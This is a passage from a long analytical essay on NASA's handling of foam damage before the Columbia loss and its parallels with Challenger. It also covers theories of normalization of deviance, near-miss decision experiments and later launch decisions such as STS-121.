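NASA's rules required the Mission Management Team to meet every day during a flight, but it met only five times during Columbia's 16-day flight. At the 21 January meeting, Ham asked for NASA's arguments for continuing to fly after foam losses on STS-87 and STS-112. She said that foam was "not really a factor during the flight" because there was not much they could do about it. Later that morning she reviewed the argument for flying STS-113 and sent a scathing email about it to Dittemore, the Shuttle program manager. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that she was mainly worried about STS-114, the next launch, which she was helping to manage.

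An entry in the engineering support log on 20 January described the debris as similar in size to the piece lost on STS-112. That piece measured about 240 cubic inches, a fifth of what investigators later estimated for Columbia's foam, and had hit a booster rather than a wing.

On 22 January, Ham asked by email whether foam was too light to do serious damage. Austin's answer began with "NO" and listed the carbon panels among the critical areas. Managers trusted Calvin Schomburg, a tile specialist who was not an expert on the carbon panels. He wrote that a large enough piece could destroy the vehicle if it hit one of 200 to 400 tile locations. But similar pieces had gouged two or three tiles on two or three earlier flights, and he expected the same this time.

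These emails show that the managers knew foam could destroy a Shuttle. They relied on a handful of earlier strikes, which had damaged tiles, to conclude that this one had done little harm.

On 23 January, flight director Steve Stich emailed Columbia's commander and pilot about the foam strike in case a reporter asked them about it. He wrote that it was otherwise "not even worth mentioning," that NASA had seen the same thing on several flights, and that there was "absolutely no concern for entry."

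At seven the next morning, the Debris Assessment Team briefed Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room. So many engineers came that some stood in the hallway. The team presented five damage scenarios and stressed that it did not know where the foam had hit and that it had used Crater far outside the range of its test data. It concluded that the analysis did not show a safety-of-flight issue.

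An hour later, McCormack summarized the briefing for the Mission Management Team without showing the charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" and possibly significant tile damage, but said the analysis did not indicate a burn-through. Ham said they had seen pieces this size before, and confirmed with him that the damage would only mean repairs after landing. Nobody asked a technical question, and the official minutes did not include the discussion.

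The team finished its last case on 26 January, assuming a gouge 30 inches long and 7 inches wide over the landing gear door, one of the most vulnerable areas. Rocha accepted Boeing's conclusion that the damage would not endanger the landing. The next day several Johnson engineers agreed with the overall assessment, but most of the engineers involved still wanted pictures.

### The managers' case

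The Los Angeles Times' *Scrutiny on NASA Decision Process* reported the managers' position a week after the accident. Dittemore said some engineers had expressed reservations, which he called normal differences over technical details. He said nobody had disagreed that Columbia could safely come home. He was right about the engineers' formal conclusion, but they had also wanted evidence that might have changed it.

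Michael Kostelnik, a senior manager in Washington, said the foam was probably larger than any on previous launches but not "out of family" with earlier problems. United Space Alliance had at first classified it as "out of family." Kostelnik said he believed NASA had "made the right decision at that time."

The managers could point to a long record of damage that shuttles had survived. Dittemore said that debris hit about 100 tiles on an average flight and that 11 flights had suffered a significant number of impacts larger than an inch. NASA officials still doubted that foam had caused the accident.

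Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, whose 1990 study had warned NASA about debris hitting the tiles, told the Los Angeles Times that she found NASA's conclusion acceptable. She would have said that the chance of an accident had slightly increased, but not that Columbia was doomed. Robert Hotz, the former Challenger commissioner, was less sympathetic, saying people had decided that tile damage was not a problem because the Shuttles kept coming back.

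Paté-Cornell's view makes it hard to call the managers' conclusion clearly unreasonable, given the analysis they had. Their decision not to look for more information is harder to defend, because the engineers doing the analysis said they needed it.

### Firing foam at a wing panel

The investigators decided to test whether foam could break a carbon panel. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, Marshall was still insisting that the foam could have been no larger than 855 cubic inches, despite overwhelming evidence that it was larger. NASA was also still relying heavily on the Crater program, and one of its working groups wanted to use the tests to validate it. The investigators therefore took a more active role and required that they approve a written plan before each test.

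Engineers at the Southwest Research Institute used a nitrogen gas gun previously used to test aircraft against bird strikes. They first fired foam at fiberglass panels to check the equipment, then at a carbon panel that had flown 30 missions on Discovery, the sixth panel out from the Orbiter's body. The foam made a 5.5-inch crack, which by itself would probably not have let in enough hot air to cause serious damage.

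Wreckage and sensor data indicated that hot air had entered Columbia's wing at panel 8. For the next test, engineers used a panel 8 that had flown 26 missions on Atlantis. They fired a 1.67-pound block of foam measuring 19 by 11.5 by 5.5 inches at 777 feet per second. The block hit the panel at an angle of about 25 degrees and knocked a hole in it roughly 16 by 17 inches.

The foam block carried about 15,700 foot-pounds of energy, although at that angle only part of its motion was directed into the panel. The panels were far tougher than the original requirement of 0.006 foot-pounds, as the tests confirmed, so the managers had some reason to think the panels were strong, but they had no test showing that a panel could survive a strike like this one.

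The test could not reproduce the accident exactly. Nobody knew the precise point of impact, so the engineers chose one that would put the greatest load on the area they were testing. They also added three degrees to the angle to allow for the foam's spin. They fired at each panel only once because carbon is brittle and hidden cracks could affect later results. The different results for panels 6 and 8 show how much the damage could vary. Two shots could not establish how often foam would make a hole, but the one hole they made disproved the belief that foam could not break a panel.

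The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that the tests had counteracted "lingering denial" of the other evidence. Investigators already knew from the wreckage and sensor data where the wing had burned through, but people who thought foam was harmless could still look for another cause. After the panel 8 test, they could no longer rule out foam as too light to have caused the damage.

### Whether NASA could have saved the crew

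Ham and Schomburg had both said during the flight that NASA could do little about serious damage. This belief had some basis. Engineers on the Debris Assessment Team had looked for a different reentry path and found none that would greatly reduce the heat on the damaged area. The crew also had no robot arm for inspecting the wing.

The investigators asked NASA to find out what it could have done if it had known about the hole. For the study, NASA assumed that managers would ask for pictures by 18 January, find them inconclusive, and send astronauts outside to inspect the wing on 20 January. By limiting their activity, the crew could have stayed in orbit until the morning of 15 February. After that, they would have run out of the canisters that removed carbon dioxide from the cabin air.

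To repair the wing, astronauts would have packed the hole with metal tools and scraps of titanium from the cabin and held them in place with a bag of water, which would freeze in space. The repair was meant to protect the wing long enough for the crew to bail out before landing. NASA rated the plan "high risk" because it could not verify that the repair would survive re-entry. The study assumed a 6-inch hole, much smaller than the one the foam made in panel 8.

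The other plan was to send Atlantis, which was due to launch on 1 March and already had its engines installed. Crews working around the clock could have had it ready by 10 February without skipping necessary tests, leaving five days to reach Columbia. Records showed that the weather would have allowed a launch. Four astronauts would have flown Atlantis alongside Columbia and helped its seven crew members across in spacesuits.

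NASA judged that a rescue using Atlantis would have been challenging but feasible. The preparations and countdown would have had to proceed without serious problems, and managers would have had to accept the same roughly 10 percent risk of losing ramp foam when Atlantis launched.

The plan also required managers to be certain of the damage before 22 January, the day NASA withdrew its request for pictures. Page had asked for pictures early enough to fit the study's timetable. A rescue might still have failed, but managers had used the belief that nothing could be done as a reason not to find out whether the damage was serious.

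### Columbia compared with Challenger

Sally Ride, who investigated both accidents, heard "echoes" of Challenger in Columbia. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board devoted a chapter to the comparison and drew on sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea that organizations can gradually accept departures from their own standards as normal.

With both Challenger and Columbia, the first decision to tolerate unexpected damage became a precedent. The investigators compared the "experience base" to an elastic waistband that stretched to fit each worse case. Flights with undamaged O-rings or no large foam loss came between the problem flights, so the warnings were mixed, and engineers usually examined each event separately.

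The final discussions in the two cases were also similar. Managers wanted engineers to prove with numbers that there was a danger and gave too little weight to the fact that the conditions were outside NASA's experience. When a senior manager asked whether anyone had anything to add, the engineers who were still worried stayed silent.

The investigators rejected Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette. They argued that a player knows the next shot may be fatal, whereas NASA's managers thought each flight was safe. This is a fair point about what managers believed, but Feynman was mainly concerned with how little they could infer about the next launch from a safe return.

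The investigators wrote that NASA had gradually downgraded both the booster joint problem and the foam loss, but this similarity is doubtful. They said the joint had gone from Criticality 1 to 1R, whereas the formal change in 1982 was from 1R to 1. The joint's problem reports were, however, marked closed just before Challenger's last flight, much as the foam loss on STS-112 was classified as an "action" shortly before Columbia's.

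The two histories also differed in several ways:

- **Written warnings:** Booster engineers left a trail of increasingly worried memos before Challenger. The investigators found nothing comparable for foam.
- **Expected repairs:** NASA had budgeted for replacing damaged tiles before the first Shuttle flew, so it was easy to treat foam strikes as more of the same. Its engineers had expected no O-ring erosion.
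- **The discussion:** The Challenger teleconference brought 34 people together for one evening. News of the foam strike spread across NASA for two weeks, through emails and separate meetings, and some engineers' concerns never reached the managers.
- **Safety staff:** Nobody invited them to the Challenger teleconference. They attended the Columbia meetings but did not challenge the analysis.

NASA could have kept Challenger's crew out of danger by delaying the launch until the weather was warmer. Columbia's crew was already in orbit with a damaged wing, so delay could help only if NASA used the time to inspect the damage and prepare a repair or rescue.

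Thiokol's engineers had recommended against launching Challenger, and their managers overruled them. Columbia's engineers asked for pictures and did not get them, but then reported finding no safety-of-flight issue.

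## Explanations of the decisions since 1986, and experiments on near misses

Investigators broadly agree on what NASA's managers did before the two accidents, but since 1986 they have disagreed about why. The managers may have known they were gambling, in which case NASA needed different managers, or they may never have received the important facts, in which case it needed better reporting. They may also have had most of the facts and sincerely believed the Shuttle was safe, and then neither change would have been enough.

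### The two investigations of 1986

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident emphasized failures in communication. It thought it highly unlikely that the people who approved Challenger's launch would have done so if they had known all the facts. This explanation is plausible for the night before the launch, since the launch director later said he would not have launched below 53 degrees. It is less convincing for the preceding years, when many people knew about the burned O-rings.

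In its *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986), the House Committee on Science and Technology disagreed with the Commission about the main cause. The committee drew on the Commission's records and its own ten hearings, with 60 witnesses. It accepted that Marshall should have passed on Thiokol's worries about the cold, but concluded that the "fundamental problem" was poor technical decision-making over several years by top people at NASA and its contractors. Information about the joint had reached every level of Shuttle management, yet nobody suggested grounding the fleet. NASA chose to keep flying during a 27-month program to correct the joint, which would have meant about 20 more flights at the 1985 rate of nine a year.

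The August 1985 briefing at headquarters supports the committee, since senior officials heard the full history of the erosion and let flights continue. But they also received a reassuring conclusion with the data. The briefing better fits a different communication problem the committee described, in which NASA's internal system passed on too much information with little indication of what was important.

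In *Casing Joint Design*, a chapter of the same report, the committee singled out the review of 8 March 1984, when Thiokol presented its limit on erosion. Hot gas had already passed the putty, so the joint was not working as designed. The committee wrote that by accepting some erosion, NASA and Thiokol had accepted "an allowable percentage of failure." Feynman made a similar point with his example of the cracked bridge.

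Calling the decisions poor does not explain why capable engineers kept making them, or why others did much the same with foam. The committee suggested part of an answer when it admitted that it had perhaps shared the human tendency to take a successful flight as a sign that all the planning behind it was sound.

### Success and the trimming of precautions

William Starbuck and Frances Milliken, who studied how organizations make decisions, developed this idea in *Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks* (1988). They argued that after repeated success, managers begin to see extra safety margin as waste and trim it a little at a time to save money or get more done. A well-made system usually survives the first cuts, which makes further cuts look reasonable. People may learn that they have cut too much only when something fails.

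If this is right, precautions should shrink during a run of successes. The history of NASA's safety organization fits that prediction. In 1983 the agency narrowed its reporting rules for the Shuttle, which it now considered operational, and it cut safety staff while the flight rate was rising. It added safety staff after Challenger, then cut them again.

The history of the joint itself fits less well. Thiokol added precautions as the damage grew. It raised the pressure of the leak check, tested damaged rings and eventually formed a task force. These precautions were inadequate, and the higher pressure probably made the erosion worse. The earlier flights were also not plain successes, because engineers could see the burned rubber. An explanation has to account for how people looked at that damage and decided it was acceptable.

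### How damage became normal

Diane Vaughan gave the best-known account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that NASA and Thiokol came to fly with a dangerous joint through a series of small decisions rather than one large one. Each decision was based on the one before, until departures from the design seemed normal. Vaughan later joined the staff of the Columbia investigation, and in *Changing NASA* (2006) she applied the same theory to foam loss.

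The theory describes a repeating sequence, which the table illustrates with events from both records.

| Step | Booster joint | Foam |
|---|---|---|
| Signal of danger | Gas burns 0.040 inch into a field-joint ring on 41-B | A large piece of the bipod ramp comes off on STS-50 and gouges the tiles |
| Analysis | Thiokol predicts burns of at most 0.090 inch and cites a test in which a ring missing 0.095 inch sealed | Engineers note that the gouge is shallow and blame poor venting |
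| Formal acceptance | Headquarters clears 41-C although gas may reach the rings again | NASA labels the damage an accepted risk |
| New baseline | Some erosion is "allowable" | Foam debris is "within experience base" |
| Next signal | Reviewers hear that the damage on 61-A is within previously accepted experience | Managers decide that STS-112 has not invalidated the reasons for accepting foam loss |

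Engineers kept accepting damage mainly because their baseline changed. They first compared the damage with a design that allowed none. Once they had accepted some, they could compare new damage with earlier damage, which made the new damage look much less alarming.

Vaughan also thought the pattern of evidence made the danger hard to recognize. Flights with little or no damage followed flights with a lot, so a repair could seem to have worked. Engineers discounted some of the worst cases because the circumstances were unusual, as with the record cold before 51-C. Other damage happened so often that people took it to mean the Shuttle was behaving as expected.

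Vaughan's account fits the joint's history well from March 1984 onward but is weaker on how the process began. She dates it from the erosion on STS-2, but the reviewers for the next flight apparently never considered that erosion, let alone analyzed and accepted it.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board came to almost the same conclusions about both accidents. This is weaker support than it appears, because Vaughan wrote most of the chapter that compares them.

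The second accident is a partial test of the theory. After Challenger, NASA allowed engineers to take part in every level of the readiness review, brought astronauts into management, set up a database of anomalies and created a safety office at headquarters. If the cause had been a few poor managers or missing procedures, these changes should have helped a good deal. In Vaughan's view, the pattern returned because NASA's political and financial position was much the same. The safety offices at its centers also still got their funding from the activities they were meant to check. But NASA had begun treating foam damage as a repair problem before the Challenger reforms, so Columbia was not an entirely new case.

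### The production culture

Normalization explains how people came to accept the damage, but not why they did not stop to study it properly. Vaughan attributed that failure to the White House and Congress, which for years had given NASA too little money for its sometimes overambitious goals. She argued that this turned the technical culture of the Apollo moon program into a "culture of production", in which people valued efficiency, deadlines, hierarchy and following rules.

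The contrast with Apollo is probably too simple. Three astronauts died in 1967 when fire broke out in their Apollo spacecraft during a ground test. According to *NASA Cultures*, the introduction to the part of the book containing Vaughan's chapter, investigators blamed the accident on poor engineering practice alone.

In the same book, Brown, a historian of technology, emphasized a growing separation between managers and engineers. Computer models had replaced hand calculation, and engineering education had moved away from design. Brown thought Boeing's engineers did not understand the limits of the Crater program because the computer hid so much of the process. But the engineers had warned that they were using Crater far outside its test data, so ignorance of its limits is an incomplete explanation.

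### Structural secrecy

Vaughan called the third part of her theory structural secrecy, meaning that the way an organization divides its work can hide a problem even if nobody is trying to conceal it. The people who knew most about the O-rings worked at Thiokol and Marshall. Officials above them depended on their analysis, and so did the safety staff, who could not afford their own tests. When the project engineers decided that damage was acceptable, that conclusion went up the hierarchy without most of their doubts. For example, the 18 pages about 51-C shrank to one chart.

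The Presidential Commission, by contrast, largely blamed particular managers for failing to report problems, and recommended changing "personnel, organization, indoctrination or all three." Vaughan thought new people in the same positions would have depended on the same summaries.

The House committee's evidence is more awkward for her, because it indicates that news of the erosion did reach the top. She could reasonably answer that the news came with an assurance that it was safe to fly. But that makes structural secrecy hard to disprove, because it can then explain both why headquarters did not know about the cold and why headquarters knew about the erosion and did nothing.

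A better test is whether outsiders with their own funding judge the same hardware differently, and some evidence suggests they do. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell's 1990 study identified the tiles whose failure was most likely to destroy an Orbiter, while NASA's projects were closing out each foam loss as a separate issue. But in 2003 she also found the managers' conclusion about Columbia acceptable, so an outsider would not necessarily have stopped them.

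### Did managers follow the rules?

Vaughan argues that NASA's managers, having followed the procedures, were convinced that they had done everything possible to make the flight safe, and were not knowingly taking a gamble. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which applies her theory to AI companies, contrasts her account with the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers weigh the drawbacks of breaking a safety rule against the benefits and break it when the benefits are greater.

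Good evidence supports part of this. The House committee found that the readiness review for Challenger's last flight followed established procedure. In 1984 Mulloy presented headquarters with the case for accepting erosion, which someone hiding a gamble would have been unlikely to do. Even Boisjoly, in his alarmed memo of July 1985, asked for a full-time team and did not ask Thiokol to stop the flights.

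But managers did not follow all the rules. NASA's rules required Marshall to tell Level II about the 1985 launch constraint, and it never did. The House Committee on Science and Technology found that Reinartz, the head of Marshall's Shuttle projects office, may also have violated the readiness review directive by not reporting the Thiokol teleconference to headquarters. During Columbia's flight, the Mission Management Team met five times, although the rules required daily meetings.

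Vaughan acknowledged an exception for Columbia. Managers expected engineers to request pictures of the wing through the proper channels, but based their own view of the danger partly on an "informal chain of command" and one influential person's opinion. So the claim about rule-following holds fairly well for formal reviews and signatures, but less well for reporting bad news.

Breaking a reporting rule is still different from knowingly risking seven lives. Managers had labeled both problems acceptable risks, so they knew there was some danger, as there is in any launch. The records contain little sign that they knew the danger was unusually large. Perhaps the best evidence that somebody had doubts is Linda Ham's email calling the rationale for flying STS-113 "lousy".

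### How much schedule pressure explains

In places, the House committee came much closer than Vaughan to describing a calculated choice. It found that NASA had prioritized meeting schedules and cutting costs over flight safety, and that the drive for 24 flights a year had directly contributed to unsafe launch operations. NASA's contracts mostly rewarded companies for meeting cost and schedule targets and put too little emphasis on safety. The committee accepted some of the blame on behalf of Congress, which along with the administration had pushed for a reliable schedule at internationally competitive prices.

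The committee could reach this conclusion without finding an order to launch, because pressure can also influence a decision by affecting which doubts seem worth the time to examine. The Presidential Commission found no evidence of a launch order from outside NASA.

In Vaughan's view, NASA always stopped flying to fix problems that could clearly destroy a Shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct, but would not give up schedule time to study an ambiguous problem thoroughly when the Shuttle seemed to tolerate it. She also argued that Mulloy and Ham concentrated on later flights because they believed the current one was safe. A minimum temperature would have affected every future launch, and turning Columbia for pictures might have delayed an important one.

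The records fit this interpretation better than they fit direct orders or no pressure. On 27 January 1986, NASA postponed Challenger's launch by a day because of crosswinds. Managers who cared only about the schedule would have been reluctant to wait, but wind was a recognized reason for delay and the temperature of the joint was not. NASA's grounding of the shuttles in 2002 over cracked fuel-line liners fits the same pattern.

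But the schedule cannot be the whole explanation, because NASA first accepted both kinds of damage before the pressure reached its height. The Shuttle had flown only twice when engineers found the erosion on STS-2. The first known loss of bipod foam came in 1983, almost 20 years before the countdown to Node 2. Schedule pressure probably does more to explain why NASA was slow to fix the problems than why it first tolerated them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the available time and money went to problems that NASA had officially classed as serious, and by then foam was not one of them.

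### The hindsight objection

Anyone who reads the records now knows which part failed, but in 1985 an engineer had to pick out the O-rings from many other problems. The House committee acknowledged in *Casing Joint Design* that criticizing other people's work is easy, particularly once something has gone wrong.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board took this objection seriously. Every mission produced anomalies, so one more was not in itself a warning of disaster. The Presidential Commission had found something similar in the Critical Items List, which included so many parts that being on it no longer seemed very serious.

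Experiments confirm that people judge a decision partly by how it turned out. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated a 1988 experiment that had used only 20 people. This time, 692 online participants rated medical decisions, and different participants were told different outcomes. They rated the same decision more favorably when it had ended well. Investigators of a fatal accident presumably have the same bias, and may be too hard on the people who approved the flight.

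However, some of the criticism was written before the accidents, so hindsight did not affect it. Ray and Miller warned in 1978 that a leak in the joint could be catastrophic, and Boisjoly predicted loss of life six months before Challenger. Hindsight probably does affect which memos people now remember. Finding out how much these warnings should have stood out would require counting the equally worried memos about parts that never failed.

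Some of the reasoning was also weak by the standards of the time. The 99 percent estimate for the bipod ramps left out earlier foam losses, a flaw that was recognizable before the Columbia accident. Before the Challenger accident, Mulloy had the information to compare the 0.171-inch burn on 51-B with the predicted maximum of 0.070 inches.

Arjen Boin and Paul Schulman, who study public organizations, argued in *Assessing NASA's Safety Culture* (2008) that the Columbia investigators had misapplied research on "high-reliability organizations", which run dangerous technology for long periods with very few accidents. The investigators had compared NASA with such organizations. In Boin and Schulman's view, NASA's human spaceflight program had never been one and could not become one. They proposed judging it instead as an organization that seeks reliability.

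The Board's own description of the Shuttle as an experimental vehicle supports their argument. A nuclear plant can usually shut down when it leaves familiar conditions, whereas NASA could learn how the Shuttle behaved in some conditions only by flying it. Todd La Porte, a political scientist who studied high-reliability organizations, made a related point in the book that includes Vaughan's chapter. He wrote that NASA fails its mission if the Shuttle never launches, just as it does when it has an accident.

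This is a fair criticism of the benchmark, but it is a weaker defense of particular decisions, because NASA could have asked for pictures of Columbia's wing without being as reliable as a nuclear plant.

Researchers who start with a disaster and work backward will often find accepted damage, deadlines and poor reporting, but they might find these in successful programs too. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show how the process works, not how often it ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found evidence of the same tendencies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. That supports Vaughan's claim that the process is common, but it also means that finding the process in an organization does not by itself show that an accident is coming.

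### Near misses that look like successes

The bias that makes investigators harsh after a disaster can also make managers lenient after a near miss. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, of Georgetown University, tested this with NASA staff.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. The manager's decisions led to success, failure, or a near miss in which luck prevented a failure. Ratings after a near miss were similar to those after a success, and both differed significantly from ratings after a failure. Professional experience with spacecraft did not remove this effect.

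Dillon and Tinsley studied what people do after learning about a near miss. Participants ran a simulated mission and decided how much risk of damage to a vehicle's wheels to accept. According to the Dillon and Tinsley companion document, one group read an extra paragraph about a near miss. Students also received payoffs for their performance. People who knew about the near miss chose the riskier option more often.

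People who felt safer after a near miss might have had a good reason, since surviving damage can be evidence of strength. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that this did not fully explain the results. People felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. The researchers suggested that the feeling came from quick association and the estimate from more deliberate reasoning.

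An invented example shows how much can depend on the way people record a near miss. Suppose engineers think a vehicle is equally likely to be weak or strong. A weak one suffers damage on half its flights, and a fifth of those cases are fatal, so it has a 10 percent chance of loss per flight. A strong one suffers damage on a tenth of its flights, and a tenth of those cases are fatal, so its chance of loss is 1 percent. Before the first flight, the average is 5.5 percent. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in light of evidence, then gives these estimates for the second:

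| What the engineers record about the first flight | Estimated chance of loss on the next |
|---|---|
| No damage | 4.2% |
| Damage, but a safe return | 8.3% |
| A safe return, ignoring whether there was damage | 5.3% |

The near miss should make these engineers more worried, because damage is much more likely if the vehicle is weak. But if they record only the safe return, they become slightly less worried.

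Other assumptions can reverse the answer. If the engineers already knew how often damage occurred and were unsure only whether the vehicle could survive it, a safe return would justify lowering their estimate of the risk. Mulloy's argument was roughly of this kind, but it depended on the next burn being similar to the last, which Feynman doubted.

### Later experiments

Dillon and Tinsley found related effects outside spaceflight. With Matthew Cronin, they argued in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011) that hearing about earlier near misses can wrongly lower people's sense of risk and make them less likely to protect themselves.

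Their next study helps explain why a near miss sometimes has the opposite effect. The security specialist Bruce Schneier drew attention to it in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015). People who interpreted a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated later danger and took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened became more cautious. Managers and engineers interpreted 51-C in both ways. Boisjoly took the black grease to mean that a joint had nearly failed, but Mulloy's chart for headquarters presented the same damage as an acceptable risk.

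Kirshner (2021) looked for the mechanism behind risky choices after near misses. The four studies in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events* connect these choices with base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how often something happens in general. Construal level theory implies that people neglect base rates more when they concentrate on the details of a particular case. Shuttle engineers often had to do that because they reviewed each anomaly separately.

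A much larger study tested whether people learn from success even when they know it is luck. In *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events*, Roberts, Hastie and Todorov (2025) asked more than 12,000 people across five experiments to predict five coin tosses. Participants then estimated how many of another 20 tosses they would predict correctly. The rational answer is 10, whatever happened before. But the average estimate rose by 0.67 to 1.2 for every extra correct guess in the first five. People who knew more about probability were more pessimistic overall, but success and failure affected their estimates about as much as everyone else's.

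Successful guessers also made slightly riskier bets in the three experiments that offered real rewards on a scale of six bets. Each correct guess moved the average choice up by 0.10 to 0.17 of a step, so someone with five correct guesses would bet less than one step higher than someone with none. Bad luck also changed people's expectations more than good luck did. The coin-toss experiments therefore support the idea that people read too much into luck, but not that a few lucky results make most people reckless. They also did not include near misses, because each guess was either right or wrong.

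Participants in these experiments misread lucky outcomes without a launch schedule, a customer or a career at stake, so NASA's managers could have made the same mistake even without pressure. But the participants mostly judged simple situations on their own, while the Shuttle's managers worked in groups for years and had engineering tests to consider. No laboratory study can establish how much of the managers' confidence came from misreading lucky outcomes.

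### What makes people notice near misses

Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers (2014), in *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects*, tried to reduce the effect. In three studies, they gave MBA students and NASA managers and contractors subtle messages about accountability, the importance of the project, or avoiding risk. People who received these messages looked at near misses more critically.

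In *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events*, Dillon, Tinsley, Peter Madsen and Edward Rogers also examined anomaly reports from NASA's unmanned missions. People reported near misses at a higher rate when the organization placed more emphasis on safety and when more was at stake in the project. Each factor made a difference on its own, and the two also interacted. The records alone could not show that the emphasis on safety caused the extra reports, but laboratory experiments confirmed that each factor helped people distinguish near misses from successes.

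Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found a similar limit in commercial aviation, according to Georgetown University's description of their study. Airlines learned from accidents and from near misses in which the danger was obvious, but they did not improve after near misses without such clear warnings. The researchers warned that success makes organizations complacent, because they settle into routines and search less for improvements.

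Better reporting would have helped with some of the Shuttle's problems, such as the STS-2 erosion that reviewers never discussed. But Thiokol measured most of the later burns to a thousandth of an inch, and NASA opened anomaly records for the bipod losses it noticed before STS-112. In those cases people had already recognized that something was wrong, but they misjudged what it meant for the next flight.

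## 2005–2026: later NASA decisions to fly with unexpected damage

After Columbia, NASA grounded its Shuttles for two and a half years and promised to carry out 15 of the investigators' recommendations before flying again. The Return to Flight Task Group, an outside panel led by former astronauts Thomas Stafford and Richard Covey, checked the work. *NASA Fails to Fully Meet Final Return to Flight Recommendations* reports that a few weeks before the launch, the panel announced that NASA had only partly met the last three, which called for stopping debris from the tank, toughening the Orbiter, and repairing its heat shield in orbit. The panel wrote in its final report that the tank "will always shed debris", perhaps in pieces large enough to do significant damage.

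### Mandatory goals become "best effort"

Before the launch, seven members of the panel wrote a harsher assessment, which appears in *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005). They accepted that the Shuttle had improved, but complained that NASA had turned mandatory achievements into "goals" when the work became difficult, and that managers treated "best effort" as a substitute for meeting a technical requirement. For example, the program stopped calling heat-shield repair mandatory for the next flight, STS-114, when it became clear that the repair would not be ready.

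They blamed much of this on the schedule. According to their list of target dates, NASA's official launch date was always less than a year away. Engineers repeatedly told the panel that they would have chosen different solutions if they had known how much time they had. On the first tanks, for example, NASA put off installing a heater to prevent ice on the liquid oxygen line and relied on a simpler fix. It later had to roll the Shuttle back from the launch pad to install the heater.

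The seven members also found that managers had again used past flights to justify a risk. Ice could have damaged the doors that covered the fuel-line openings in the Orbiter's belly, and debris had hit the area around them. The program accepted the risk because no earlier flight had suffered critical damage there, and it gave "flight history" as its official reason.

When Discovery launched on STS-114 on 26 July 2005, a one-pound piece of foam came off the tank. It was more than half as heavy as the piece that had destroyed Columbia, but it missed the Orbiter. NASA had removed the bipod ramps by then. This piece came from one of the two PAL ramps, long foam ridges that shielded pipes and cables on the side of the tank from the airflow.

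### Two votes against STS-121

NASA also removed the PAL ramps, which left 37 smaller pieces of foam, called ice/frost ramps, over the metal brackets that held the pipes and cables in place. Engineers had found that cracks could form where thick foam lay on top of other foam. *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006) reports that the largest piece known to have come off one of these ramps weighed about 0.09 pounds. In computer models, pieces of up to 0.2 pounds could break away, heavy enough to cause catastrophic damage at the worst possible time and place. NASA tested a new design in a wind tunnel, but it failed.

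The engineering directorate classified the ramps as "probable/catastrophic", meaning that over about 100 flights their foam would probably destroy an Orbiter. NASA considered this category an unacceptable risk and had never launched a Shuttle with a system formally in it. At the readiness review in June 2006, safety chief Bryan O'Connor and chief engineer Chris Scolese both voted against launching STS-121, but Administrator Michael Griffin decided to launch.

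SpaceRef's *NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing (Transcript)* (2006) records the press conference where Griffin gave his reasons. He disputed the word "probable". The Shuttle had flown 114 times with these ramps, and they had caused neither of its two losses, so he had trouble believing that they would probably cause one in the next 16 flights.

The engineers' estimate covered about 100 flights rather than just the next 16. If "probable" means just over a 50 percent chance of a loss in 100 flights, the risk is about 0.7 percent per flight. At that rate, NASA had about a 45 percent chance of completing 114 flights without losing an Orbiter to the ramps, so its record was weak evidence against the engineers. But the same rate gives only about a 1 in 10 chance of a loss in the next 16 flights, so Griffin and the engineers could both have been right.

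Griffin also admitted that the models predicted a worse problem than the flights had shown, and called this a red flag that NASA did not understand the foam well enough. Bill Gerstenmaier, who ran space operations, said something was apparently preventing the cracks from causing larger losses, but nobody knew what. He thought NASA almost needed to fly to get more data. This argument is uncomfortable because engineers who do not know what has protected a vehicle cannot tell when it will stop working.

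Griffin's stronger argument was that if foam damaged Discovery, the astronauts could still reach the International Space Station, inspect the damage, and wait there for repairs or rescue. He said he would have had to think harder about launching without that refuge. He was prepared to risk the vehicle because the government planned to retire the Shuttle in 2010 and NASA needed it to finish the station. He said he would not want to continue the program if he lost another Shuttle.

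O'Connor and Scolese wanted NASA to redesign the ramps before the launch, but they said in *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery* (2006) that they did not consider the foam a threat to the crew's safe return. On the flight certificate, each man wrote by hand that he was "no-go" but did not object to the launch. O'Connor told reporters that the ramps were "just barely" in the unacceptable range.

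O'Connor acknowledged that the refuge had a weakness. NASA would not have had time to change the ramps on the rescue Shuttle, so it would have had to launch a second crew with the same fault that had stranded the first.

The decision still looks better than the one to fly STS-113 in 2002, although Griffin also relied on past flights and had a deadline. Wayne Hale, by then the Shuttle program manager, put the ramps at the top of the risk chart because he did not think he should accept the risk on his own authority. Griffin heard the objections in person before he decided. Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely, and NASA kept working on a better ramp.

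### What broke off Orion's heat shield

NASA built the Orion capsule to take four astronauts to the Moon and back. It returns at nearly 25,000 miles per hour, about 40 percent faster than a capsule from the space station. Its heat shield consists of 186 blocks of Avcoat, a resin containing silica fibers and tiny glass spheres. As the Avcoat heats, its outer layer chars and gradually wears away, and the gases it gives off carry away much of the heat.

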